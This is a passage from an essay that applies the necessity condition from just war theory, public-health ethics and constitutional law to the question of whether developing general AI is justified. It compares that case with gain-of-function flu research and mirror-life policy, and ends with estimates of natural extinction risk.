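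Humanity also differs from a patient because it consists of many people, whose interests can conflict. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Suppose that launching it has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise gives each person 20 extra years. Someone with five years left can then expect 17.5 years on average (70% of 25). Someone with 60 years left can expect only 56 (70% of 80), so the launch makes them worse off. A surgeon could operate on only the first person, but a developer who launches superintelligence puts both at risk.

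Finally, patients can ask about safer treatments. An informed patient might still choose the riskier operation, but a surgeon who chose it without asking would seriously wrong them. McMahan has a similar doubt about rescuers who accept extra injuries on a victim's behalf. So even if surgery is the right model, the necessity condition applies, and it is probably stricter when nobody has asked the patient.

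Bostrom seems to accept that a less dangerous way to get the same benefits would weaken the case for building risky AI. He says that if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years without general AI, it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years while AI became safer.

### Risks that are in everyone's interest

The surgery analogy has some support from moral theory. Contractualists think an act is right only if the person doing it could justify it to every individual, without adding up small benefits to many people to outweigh a great loss to one. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) developed a version for risky choices, in which the act must be justified by each person's prospects beforehand rather than by how things turn out for whoever is unluckiest.

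Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view using Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others, so about 1,000 children will die. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the safe one. Anyone choosing for a single child would pick the risky vaccine. Since the same is true of every child, Frick thinks we should pick it for all of them. We could then tell the parents of those who died that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew.

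If general AI would improve everyone's prospects, its developers could say much the same. They would still need to show that it was better for people than the other options, and not just better than doing nothing, though they would not need to show that it prevented five times as much harm as it caused. As Rüger formulates Frick's principle, we should choose an option that gives every person better prospects than every alternative does. Suppose another vaccine gave each child a 99.99% chance of surviving unharmed. About 900 more children would live, and nobody could justify using the 99.9% vaccine by pointing out that it was better than a paralysed leg. Frick's argument may remove the demanding lesser-evil ratio, but developers would still have to meet the necessity condition.

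Rüger rejects the argument, using a case with 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot one hostage dead or fire at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save their lives but leave them disfigured, at a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we know that Zeta would be the one to die, contractualists should save her and let the others suffer the smaller harm. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the dangerous one, each hostage's expected well-being is slightly higher if the villain shoots at that box (about 9.62, against 9.52). Frick's view therefore implies that we should let him kill whoever is inside. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make that acceptable.

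This objection is weaker when the risk is extinction, because there would be no unlucky minority. It matters more for AI disasters that would kill some groups and spare others, because merely learning which groups would die could make the project wrong without changing the number of deaths.

Extinction raises a different problem for Frick's approach. Each child has the same prospects whether there is a 0.1% chance that all million die together or each faces a separate 0.1% risk, so someone who looks only at individual prospects would treat the two cases as equally bad. But if the million children were all of humanity, most people would probably think the risk of losing everyone at once was much worse.

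### Which benefits count

Thomas Hurka counts a benefit in favour of war only if it is suitably connected to the war's just cause. If we applied a similar rule strictly to the case for building general AI, we would count reductions in catastrophic risk but not cures for cancer.

Hurka couldn't find a feature that all the permitted benefits share, but Rodin thinks he has found one. On his view, when a justification depends on the attacker's liability, the only benefit that counts is averting harms for which the attacker is responsible. That would explain why Hurka treats economic damage done by an aggressor differently from a wartime boom. If Rodin is right, there is little reason to apply the same restriction to general AI, which has no aggressor.

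Lesser-evil justifications allow more benefits to count, but not all of them. Rodin imagines a man who drives home at 200 miles per hour to keep a promise to his wife. The man thinks that if he kills a pedestrian, he can use the victim's organs to save a patient. That benefit cannot help justify the risk, because it would come from the harm he is risking. But if he were speeding to collect his wife, a surgeon, for an urgent operation, the life she would save could count. Medical cures from general AI could count in the same way, since they would come from the project's success. By the same reasoning, developers could not count the safety lessons the world might learn from a disaster they had caused.

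So cures should probably count, but counting them doesn't make every argument for general AI sound. Someone who says general AI is justified because it would prevent wars and pandemics can't defend that claim by adding that it would cure ageing, which is a different and perhaps better argument. Adding centuries to a life also less clearly prevents a harm than curing a sick child does. Bostrom considers the view that living much past seventy adds little to a person's life, and rejects it because old age today involves so much illness and loss. He grants that accepting this view would make the best time to build general AI significantly later.

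Counting more benefits makes it easier for general AI to beat doing nothing, but it also increases the benefits that the alternatives have to match. The table continues the earlier example and adds a package of safer measures. The figures are invented and given in percentage points of existential risk. The last row expresses health benefits as the risk reduction that would be equally valuable.

| | General AI | Safer package | Difference |
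|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Other risks averted | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Value of health benefits | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If only risk reduction counts, general AI provides 2 extra points of protection for 2.8 extra points of risk, so it is unnecessary. If health counts too, the extra benefit rises to 3.5 points and general AI passes the test, at least if we give no special weight to the added risk.

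### Restating the test for AI

Work that applies just war principles to technology tends to concern weapons. Regan and Davidovic discuss military systems that use AI to help select targets. They draw on the ethics of preparing for war, which is closer to the case of general AI than self-defence is, because it applies even if nobody has attacked yet. They accept that states may invest in these weapons to protect their people, but argue that states must test the weapons rigorously before deploying them and avoid developing them in ways that alarm other states into deploying their own without enough testing. If something similar is true of general AI, the risk that a developer adds includes the risk from any extra carelessness its project provokes in rivals.

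The necessity condition can then be written as a comparison between two options. Building general AI is necessary, compared with a safer option, only if

*extra benefit > w × extra risk*

where both sides use the same units and reflect what a reasonable person could know now. The weight *w* is how much more a harm counts when the developer imposes it than when the developer fails to prevent it. On the surgery model, *w* is 1. On the usual trolley standard, it is about 5. In the table, with health included, general AI passes only if *w* is below 1.25 (3.5 divided by 2.8).

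A value of *w* somewhat above 1 seems reasonable. Unlike the man on the trolley track, the people at risk mostly stand to benefit, but they haven't agreed to the risk and can't avoid it. We may not be able to make the weight precise, so a case for general AI is weak if it works only when *w* is almost exactly 1.

Necessity also depends on which options are compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a victim who destroys his own taser and can then stop an attacker only by shooting him. Jonas Haeg argues that such past choices make no difference to defence against culpable attackers, but make it harder to justify harming people who are not culpable. If he is right, developers or governments that had neglected safer measures could not simply leave those measures out of the comparison.

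McMahan's method starts with the least harmful option and works up. Applied to AI, it might start with existing models, arms control and pandemic defences, then consider adding more capable narrow AI, then general AI with little autonomy, and finally general AI that acts on its own for long periods. Each step would have to justify its extra risk, and the final choice would have to be better than the options rejected along the way. This puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the riskier step. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) likewise holds that those who want to build general AI must show that the risks are manageable, but denies that this amounts to a ban. A defender could meet the burden for general AI but not for autonomous systems.

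## What do public-health ethics and law mean by the least restrictive alternative?

Public-health officials and judges often have to decide whether a milder measure would do, usually when a government wants to limit someone's freedom to protect other people. The standard advice is to choose the least restrictive alternative, meaning the measure that infringes least on freedom among those that reach the goal. This is a form of the necessity condition, but in practice officials and judges also have to settle who must prove that a milder measure would fail and how well the milder measure has to work.

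### Five conditions and a tuberculosis patient

Suppose a man with infectious tuberculosis keeps missing his medication, and the health department wants to detain him until he is cured. New York City used detention facilities for patients like him during an outbreak of drug-resistant tuberculosis in the early 1990s, as Wilkinson notes in *Contagious Disease and Self-Defence* (2007). A less restrictive option is directly observed therapy, in which a reliable person watches him take each dose, perhaps at home.

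Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions for measures that protect health but infringe on some other value, such as liberty or privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. Detention is effective if it will probably stop the man infecting others. It is proportionate if that benefit outweighs his loss of liberty, which is plausible for tuberculosis but not for a cold. It may fail the necessity condition, because the department should not detain him if supervised treatment at home would cure him just as reliably. If the department does have to detain him, least infringement requires it to restrict him no more than it needs to, and to tell only the people who need to know about his illness. Public justification requires it to explain the detention to him and to the public.

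Anyone who favours detention bears what Childress and colleagues call "the burden of moral proof". They need a good-faith belief, backed by reasons, that coercion is necessary, but they don't usually have to try the milder measure first. If the same rule applied to general AI, its defenders would have to explain why they expected arms control to fall short, but they would not have to wait for it to fail.

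The answer can also change with technology. Activists and officials called for compulsory HIV screening of pregnant women before doctors had any effective treatment, and Childress and colleagues think those proposals failed all five conditions. Once doctors knew that the drug zidovudine could interrupt transmission from mother to child, the case for some kind of screening became much stronger. People then argued about whether screening should be voluntary for everyone or compulsory in high-risk communities.

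Some of the paper's ten authors thought the word "necessity" was too strong, and a note describes this condition as probably the most controversial. Whatever they called it, they wanted to stop officials from relying on effectiveness and proportionality alone.

### How well does the milder measure have to work?

Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that two of the five conditions, necessity and least infringement, are the same. "Necessary" must mean that no equally effective measure would infringe less, which is also what least infringement requires. If it meant "the only way to reach a goal", paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment would be unnecessary whenever the government could detain them instead.

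Allen and Selgelid argue that the conditions cannot be separated by saying that necessity concerns the kind of measure and least infringement concerns its degree, since a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks would in effect be a ban. A milder kind of measure can also be worse in a particular case. They imagine a modest tax that applies only in poor areas and prevents as much obesity as a nationwide ban. The ban might well be the lesser infringement, because the tax unfairly burdens people who are already badly off. Similarly, narrow AI is not necessarily less dangerous than general AI, since a narrow system for designing viruses could be worse than a general one that only answers questions.

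The more serious limitation is that the condition compares only measures that work equally well. Suppose an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit for 1 unit of moral harm, and quarantine produces 20 units of benefit for 10 of harm. Education does more good per unit of harm, but the condition does not favour it because quarantine does twice as much good overall. Under Seth Lazar's version of necessity, which can compare the two, quarantine narrowly passes because it adds 10 units of benefit for 9 more units of harm.

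This is why *Good reasons to vaccinate* describes the least restrictive alternative as a very weak principle, one that applies only when options are equally effective. When they are not, the paper's test is whether the extra coercion is proportionate to the extra benefit over the next best option, which is close to Lazar's test. Kass (2001) takes a middle position in *An Ethics Framework for Public Health*. She requires officials to choose the less burdensome programme even if it works slightly less well, as long as it does not significantly reduce the benefits.

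A rule limited to equally effective options would be too lenient on general AI. If general AI prevented even slightly more harm than every safer option, none of those options would count against it, however much risk it added. Kass's rule is better, but it leaves open what to do when choosing a safer option would lose significant protection but avoid a much larger danger. Comparing the extra benefit with the extra risk covers both cases.

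### Adding general AI to the alternatives

Officials also don't have to choose just one measure. Quarantine slows the spread of a disease, while a larger supply of medicine helps people who already have it. If the goal is simply to protect public health, permitting only the less intrusive of the two would leave people ill needlessly. Allen and Selgelid therefore think the condition should apply only when officials will use one measure to reach one specific goal. If using both would produce a greater net benefit, both may be acceptable.

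Governments could likewise pursue arms control, pandemic defences and narrow AI together, since these deal with different dangers or with different parts of the same danger. But a defender of general AI can accept all of these measures and propose adding general AI to them. That proposal should be judged by how much protection general AI would add, even if the safer measures would do better than general AI on its own. The amount added depends on how far the protection from general AI overlaps with the protection from the other measures.

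The invented figures used earlier show how much this matters. Other dangers pose a 10% existential risk. General AI averts 6 percentage points of that risk and adds 3, while a package of safer measures averts 4 and adds 0.2. The table leaves out health benefits and adds the risks together.

| Choice | Other risk remaining | Risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| General AI only | 4 | 3 | 7 |
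| Safer package only | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Both, with complete overlap | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Both, with partial overlap | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

With complete overlap, general AI prevents everything that the package would have prevented, so the two together avert only 6 points, and adding general AI to the package raises total risk from 6.2% to 7.2%. With partial overlap, I assume that general AI removes 60% of the risk the package leaves, and total risk falls to 5.6%. General AI is worse than the package if we must choose one. But adding it to the package averts another 3.6 points of risk and creates 3, so it would still be worth adding if the weight on imposed harm (*w* in the earlier formula) were below 1.2.

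A defender therefore has good reason to look for disasters that the other measures would miss. But critics can reply that better narrow AI, if it could be added to the package first, might prevent some of those disasters and leave fewer for general AI to address.

### Three legal tests

International human rights law allows states to limit some rights when this is "necessary". Under the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a necessary limit must respond to a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The state must justify the limit, and it may not use more restrictive means than its purpose requires. The Principles contain no explicit rule about milder measures that work nearly as well.

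Many constitutional courts apply a test in stages. Canada's version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 1986 decision in *R. v. Oakes*. A government must show that its goal is important enough to justify limiting a right, that the limit is rationally connected to the goal, and that the limit impairs the right as little as possible. The limit's benefits must also outweigh its harms. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains that the government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities. Courts usually expect scientific evidence if it is available, but may accept reason and logic if the evidence is inconclusive or impossible to obtain.

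The least-impairment stage, known as minimal impairment, was one of the main issues in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* in 2009. Alberta required a photograph for every driving licence, and members of a small religious community believed that the Second Commandment forbade them to be photographed. They asked instead for licences without photographs, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". The court said that a milder measure must achieve the government's goal "in a real and substantial manner", though it doesn't have to work exactly as well as the law it would replace. It held that the stamped licence would not meet this standard because, without a photograph on file for every driver, a criminal could steal a driver's identity and produce a fake licence that officials could not check. The photograph rule passed this stage, and the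 court went on to weigh its benefits against its harms.

Much depended on how the court described the goal. It took the goal to be the security of the licensing system, which any exemption would weaken. If the goal had been to reduce identity theft in general, exempting a few hundred people would have made little difference, because more than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence. The court also warned against accepting a description of the goal so strict that no alternative could meet it. That warning is relevant to general AI. If the goal is to make pandemics much less likely, vaccines and better monitoring may achieve it in a real and substantial manner. If the goal is to guard against every catastrophe with a single technology, general AI may be the only candidate, but mainly because the goal has been described that way.

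The minimal-impairment stage leaves out the option of doing nothing, because that would not achieve the goal. A law can therefore be the least restrictive way to reach its goal and still do too much harm, which is why the final weighing matters. Lazar's account normally rules this out because it includes doing nothing among the options.

When a law restricts a fundamental liberty, American courts apply a test called strict scrutiny, which puts a heavier burden on the government. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law under which operators of commercial websites faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to children. Operators could defend themselves by showing that they had checked visitors' ages, for instance by asking for a credit card. The challengers argued that filtering software on home computers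 would restrict less speech.

Under the court's rule, a law fails if a less restrictive measure would be at least as effective, and the government has to prove that it would not be. The government could not do this just by pointing out that filters sometimes fail. Filters could block foreign websites, which the law could not reach and which one witness estimated held 40% of the harmful material. Nobody had shown how often filters blocked too much or too little. The court therefore kept the law on hold until a trial, without requiring the challengers to prove that filters worked better.

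The Canadian standard is formally more favorable to alternatives than the American rule, because it accepts ones that work slightly less well. In practice, the American rule can be harder for the government to satisfy, because the government loses if the evidence is missing. Canadian courts also give legislatures some leeway on complex social problems.

The American court refused to take existing rules as a starting point and ask whether the new law would add anything, because almost any restriction could pass that test. It objected that such a test counts the extra benefit and ignores the extra restriction. That objection does not rule out adding general AI to a package of safer measures, but a defender must show that the extra benefit would more than offset the added risk, not just that general AI would help.

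### Imaginary alternatives and missing evidence

A clever critic can nearly always think of a less intrusive measure, so a strict test might forbid almost everything. Canadian courts therefore let governments choose from a range of reasonable options, and do not strike down a law merely because they can imagine a better one. The American court similarly asked about "available, effective alternatives".

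An alternative can also cost too much. Wilkinson compares public health with self-defence, where people should avoid an attacker if they can, but do not have to flee to Australia and change their identity. He concludes that officials need not always choose a slightly milder measure if it is far more expensive. (When their own past neglect has left no milder option, *Cause for coercion* holds that they remain accountable for it.)

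A critic of general AI therefore has to propose alternatives that people could put in place, not a perfect disarmament treaty that no government would sign. The alternatives need not be in place already. In the American case, families would have had to choose to install filters, but the court still counted filters as an alternative because Congress could encourage their use. Defenders of general AI should be equally realistic about their own proposal, because it is unfair to compare treaties that countries sometimes break with an imagined AI that always works as intended.

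Kass applies a similar standard to combined programmes. Several measures together may be justified even if none would be enough alone, but officials need data showing that the combination is likely to work. If they have only assumed that it will, they should do more research first. So critics who propose a set of safer measures need evidence that together they would provide adequate protection.

The principle is harder to apply when nobody knows how well the alternatives work. Allen and Selgelid discuss a dispute over bans on trans fats, which David Resnik argued might be unnecessary because education and food labels might do as much good. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would very probably die while officials waited to find out. Allen and Selgelid doubt that either side should automatically bear the burden of proof. Delay also needs a justification when it leads to deaths,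 and someone who says that education would work equally well ought to provide some evidence.

Bostrom makes much the same complaint about delaying superintelligence. But unlike a ban on trans fats, developing superintelligence could kill everyone, and the burden of proof should probably depend on what could go wrong. Kass's rule of thumb is that the greater the burdens a programme imposes, the stronger the evidence for it must be. By that rule, both sides need evidence, but a developer who risks extinction needs much more of it than a government that proposes a short delay. Allen and Selgelid suggest replacing pass-or-fail conditions with a scale, on which a measure is more or less acceptable depending partly on how confident we are about its burdens. That would suit AI risk, where most of the numbers are guesses, but people would still have to decide how much confidence is enough to go ahead.

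### Applying the test to a ban on general AI

These rules mainly protect people's freedom and privacy from the state. General AI threatens people's lives, and private companies are doing most of the development. Rules for experiments on dangerous pathogens are a closer match in that respect. Childress and colleagues note that private groups often have more freedom than governments to run health programmes, because they don't have to justify themselves to the public as governments do. It would be odd to extend that freedom to a project that endangers people who never joined it.

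Restricting AI also infringes liberty, so the test applies to bans too. If compulsory safety testing, or a ban on only highly autonomous systems, would give people substantial protection, a government would bear the burden of proof for a complete ban on general AI and would find it hard to justify.

Under ordinary human-rights rules, a state can limit certain rights to deal with a serious threat to health or to protect people's lives, even if the danger is not imminent. A legislature could try to justify a ban on that basis. Opponents might cite the stricter requirements in the Siracusa Principles for suspending rights in an emergency. The state must be responding to an actual or imminent danger, may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger", and must rely on its ordinary powers if those are adequate. Extinction caused by a machine that nobody has built yet seems to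 be a potential danger, but these requirements do not apply to a ban that limits rights under the ordinary rules.

Restricting a developer is also morally different from endangering a bystander. Childress and colleagues accept that society may use coercion to stop people imposing serious risks on others who have not agreed to them. Wilkinson goes further and treats isolating a contagious patient as a form of self-defence. On his account, isolating the patient is proportionate if it prevents at least as much harm as it causes, whereas overriding a bystander's rights is proportionate only if it does considerably more good than harm. A developer whose system might kill people resembles the contagious patient.

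But Wilkinson does not extend this argument to compulsory quarantine, which also confines people who were exposed to a disease but never caught it. He regards them as innocent bystanders. A ban on all general AI would similarly restrict some developers whose systems would have been harmless, and self-defence would not justify restricting them. This favours rules that target only the dangerous systems, if regulators can identify them in advance. If they can't, a temporary ban would infringe on developers' freedom less than a permanent one, especially if it had the prompt and regular independent reviews that the Siracusa Principles require of emergency measures.

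## How have dangerous biology experiments been judged by their alternatives?

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a model for people. The teams hoped to help the world prepare for a flu pandemic, but the altered virus might have caused one if it had escaped. Defenders of such work, like defenders of general AI, accept a new danger to reduce an existing one. Critics replied that safer research would protect people better, and for several years the United States required officials to consider safer alternatives.

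### Making a virus more contagious in order to prepare for it

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, by the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), judges such experiments against the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for research on human subjects that dates from the trials of Nazi doctors. The Code contains versions of both proportionality (the risk must not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem) and necessity (the results must be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study"). As Selgelid (2016) notes in *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors accept that the Code was meant for experiments on human subjects, but think its principles also cover research that endangers the public.

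Lipsitch and Galvani start their estimate of the danger with laboratory accidents. American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment have about two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Lipsitch and Galvani estimate that a flu infection would then have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. At 10%, the whole programme would have about a 1.8% risk of causing a pandemic. Simple outbreak models put the chance of wide spread between 5% and 60%, so the total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 11%.

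They called for an impartial assessment rather than multiplying this probability by a death toll. If the escaped virus would kill a million people, a figure chosen only for illustration, the programme would cause 18,000 deaths on average, or about 180 per laboratory per year. The best laboratories may be safer than this, but others that copied the published work might be less safe.

Supporters expected two main benefits from learning which mutations made bird flu contagious. Health officials could look for those mutations in wild viruses, and vaccine makers could get a head start. Lipsitch and Galvani doubted both. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of dangerous bird flu, but one of the main databases received only about 1,400 genetic sequences of H5N1 from birds, and most were over eight months old when they became public. A mutation can also have different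 effects in different strains, so a list of dangerous mutations might mislead. Even a clear warning might not prompt much action. Most of China's live bird markets stayed open when another bird flu, H7N9, infected people and showed several signs of pandemic potential.

The safer methods on their list include computer models of viral proteins, tests on single proteins or on viruses that cannot reproduce, and comparisons of strains from birds and people. They also recommended work on universal flu vaccines and faster vaccine production. They argued that these approaches would usually cost less, let researchers study many more strains, and offer more protection with less risk. If they are right, there is no trade-off between safety and benefit, and the dangerous experiments are unnecessary even on the simplest version of the condition. They conceded that fully understanding how flu spreads between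 people would eventually require work with whole viruses, but suggested using seasonal strains, to which people already have some immunity.

The researchers' best reply is that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions. *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) describes their view that other methods can suggest that a virus might become contagious, but only making a contagious version proves that it can. This is reasonable, because contagiousness depends on how all the parts of a virus work together. It is less clear how much protection the proof would add, especially if officials do not act on strong warnings they already have.

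In 2016, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific examined the benefits of these experiments on behalf of the US government. Evans reports that Gryphon found them uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public-health goals concerning flu, and for 3 of 13 concerning the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Those figures give each side some support, because safer methods could serve most of the goals but a ban would give up some benefit on the rest. For instance, the government let some work on MERS resume soon after pausing funding, because researchers needed an animal in which to study the disease.

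### What counted as an alternative

The pause began in October 2014 and covered flu, SARS and MERS. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects. Reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. The wording came from guidance that OSTP (2017), the White House science office, had published that January.

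Evans thinks hardly any experiment could fail that second condition. Scientists who change their method usually change the question slightly too. Finding out which mutations would make a particular strain contagious may require altering that strain. There are many more ways to learn how to spot dangerous flu viruses in the wild, and that knowledge is closer to what the public is paying for.

An example from Evans illustrates a separate problem with the words "equally efficacious". One experiment has a 90% chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people, and a 0.01% chance of starting a pandemic that kills a billion. On average, it saves 9 million people and kills 100,000. A safer experiment has the same two probabilities, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. On average, it saves 8.91 million people and kills 1,000. Choosing the riskier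 experiment therefore saves 90,000 more people on average but kills 99,000 more, so it fails Seth Lazar's version of necessity even if we give no extra weight to harm that researchers cause. But a reviewer who read "equally efficacious" strictly would have to ignore the safer experiment, because its vaccine would save 1% fewer people.

In 2016 the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended looking for safer approaches that would provide "the same or very similar information". A draft from NSABB (2022) went further and proposed asking whether there were safer ways of "obtaining the benefits sought". That wording would have let reviewers compare a dangerous flu experiment with work on a universal vaccine.

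*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from the department's preparedness office, lists only four projects that reached the reviewers. The reviewers approved two, both referred in 2018, after recommending changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. They found no safer method that was equally good for either. They turned down the dangerous parts of the other two, which the funding agency had referred in 2019 and 2024. The list gives no reasons for those refusals, so they may have had nothing to do with alternatives.

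The department was also judging research that one of its agencies wanted to fund, and that agency decided which projects to refer. Lipsitch and Galvani had wanted a wider, international discussion not dominated by people with an interest in doing or funding the research. Such a conflict of interest matters when judging necessity, because whoever proposes a project usually chooses the research question, and that choice can rule out most of the alternatives.

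### From comparing experiments to banning them

In 2024 the government combined these rules with older ones on research that people could misuse. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous, and to replace the 2024 policy with stricter rules.

The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if this could seriously harm society. A new independent body will review borderline proposals. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but applicants and their institutions still write the risk-benefit assessments it will use.

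The 2026 policy has no test of safer alternatives. Applicants with borderline projects must plan changes to their experiments to avoid creating a more dangerous pathogen, which may lead some to safer methods. But nobody has to compare how much protection the different methods would provide. For the banned research, the government has in effect decided in advance that the risks outweigh the benefits.

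A general ban can make sense if nearly every experiment in a category would fail a case-by-case review, especially when one mistaken approval could start a pandemic. But such a category is hard to define. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September 2026 that about 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended for now. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the policy might be too lax or too strict in practice.

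The American Society for Microbiology also objected. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. This is an argument that the ban is unnecessary, because better laboratories might reduce the danger enough while restricting scientists less. On Lipsitch and Galvani's figures, halving the rate of infections would roughly halve the risk of a pandemic, from 1.8% to 0.95%. Whether that is enough depends on how much the experiments add to what safer methods can do, and the policy does not make that comparison.

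### Giving up mirror life before anyone builds it

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses one form of the building blocks of proteins and one form of the building blocks of DNA. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by their shape, so they might not recognise or destroy a mirror bacterium.

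In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that someone might be able to build such bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and that the bacteria could pose an extraordinary threat. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of the scientists recall in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

According to the warning, most of the benefits of mirror life do not require a whole organism. The main hope is for drugs that the body breaks down less easily, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress. Chemists can make mirror molecules for such drugs without making anything that can reproduce. Mirror bacteria might one day produce the molecules more cheaply, but that gain would be small compared with the danger of an infection that people, animals and plants could not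 fight off.

Two researchers who had spent much of their careers on synthetic cells argued in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that work to develop mirror life should stop unless compelling evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. That is stricter than the 2017 rule on pathogens, under which a scientifically sound project could go ahead if its benefits justified its risks and no equally good method was safer.

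Scientific bodies have been more cautious about taking a position. In a news item, the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quoted Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the scientists behind the warning, as saying that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed. It also reported plans for meetings at the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop whose participants discussed mirror molecules separately from mirror cells that could live and reproduce on their own, but it is not a consensus statement.

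RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working with China and other scientific powers to stop anyone from creating mirror life, and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still put the technology 10 to 30 years away. By then, the U.S. government had included mirror organisms in its ban on funding. But Huxiu reported that no government had outlawed the research, and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was wise at this stage.

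So far, researchers have lost very little by giving up mirror life. The Congressional Research Service identified two American grants for work on mirror cells, awarded in 2019 and worth nearly $4 million together, but could not establish how much China and the European Union had spent. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and researchers could still work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. Flu researchers stood to lose more in 2014 because they already had laboratories, grants and published results that depended on the disputed methods.

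Money and careers do not explain the whole difference. Mirror life also seems to threaten more harm than altered flu viruses and to offer fewer benefits that scientists cannot get in other ways. Still, people who have not yet built careers around a technology can probably judge its alternatives more fairly.

### Where general AI differs

General AI is well past that stage. Companies already sell it, and many of the people who know most about its risks work for those companies. If developers alone decide whether safer options are good enough, they have a much larger conflict of interest than a health department reviewing its own grants.

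AI companies can also use the flu researchers' argument. A company might say that it has to build a more capable model to find out whether such models are dangerous, because studying weaker ones couldn't answer that question. This may be true. But if the aim is to protect people from dangerous AI, not building the model might protect them better than an experiment that reveals the danger by creating it.

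General AI's many uses make it harder to compare with its alternatives. Mirror molecules can replace mirror bacteria in making drugs because both would serve much the same purpose, but replacing general AI would take a combination of different measures.

Withholding public money is also less effective at stopping research that has commercial value. The American rules rely mainly on this method, and the ban still doesn't cover privately funded pathogen research. Withholding grants might stop most work on mirror cells, but it would hardly slow companies that fund general AI with sales and private investment.

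## How large are the risks that general AI might reduce?

If humanity faced almost no existential risk apart from AI, general AI would have little to protect people from, and even a small risk from building it would be disproportionate. If the other risks are large, a fairly dangerous AI might still be worth building. Defending general AI on these grounds therefore requires at least rough estimates of the other risks. The evidence on natural hazards is good, but estimates for human-made dangers, which matter much more here, are mostly informed guesses.

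### Natural hazards

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be surprising if nature were likely to wipe us out in any given century. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival record to limit the yearly chance of natural extinction. If that chance is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *μ*)ᵗ. At 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have had a one-in-ten chance. The true rate is therefore almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second, which is about 0.1% per century. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers this probable limit to about 0.01% per century.

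A long record of survival is evidence that extinction risk is low, even though only survivors can look back at their own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether such a record could just be luck, using several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If the risk were high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and would therefore have a short record. The exception is a model in which science always takes the same very long time to develop, which they find implausible.

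The limit covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. It applies less well to natural diseases, which air travel now helps spread. But it means that protection from asteroids and volcanoes adds little to the case for general AI.

### Estimates by cause

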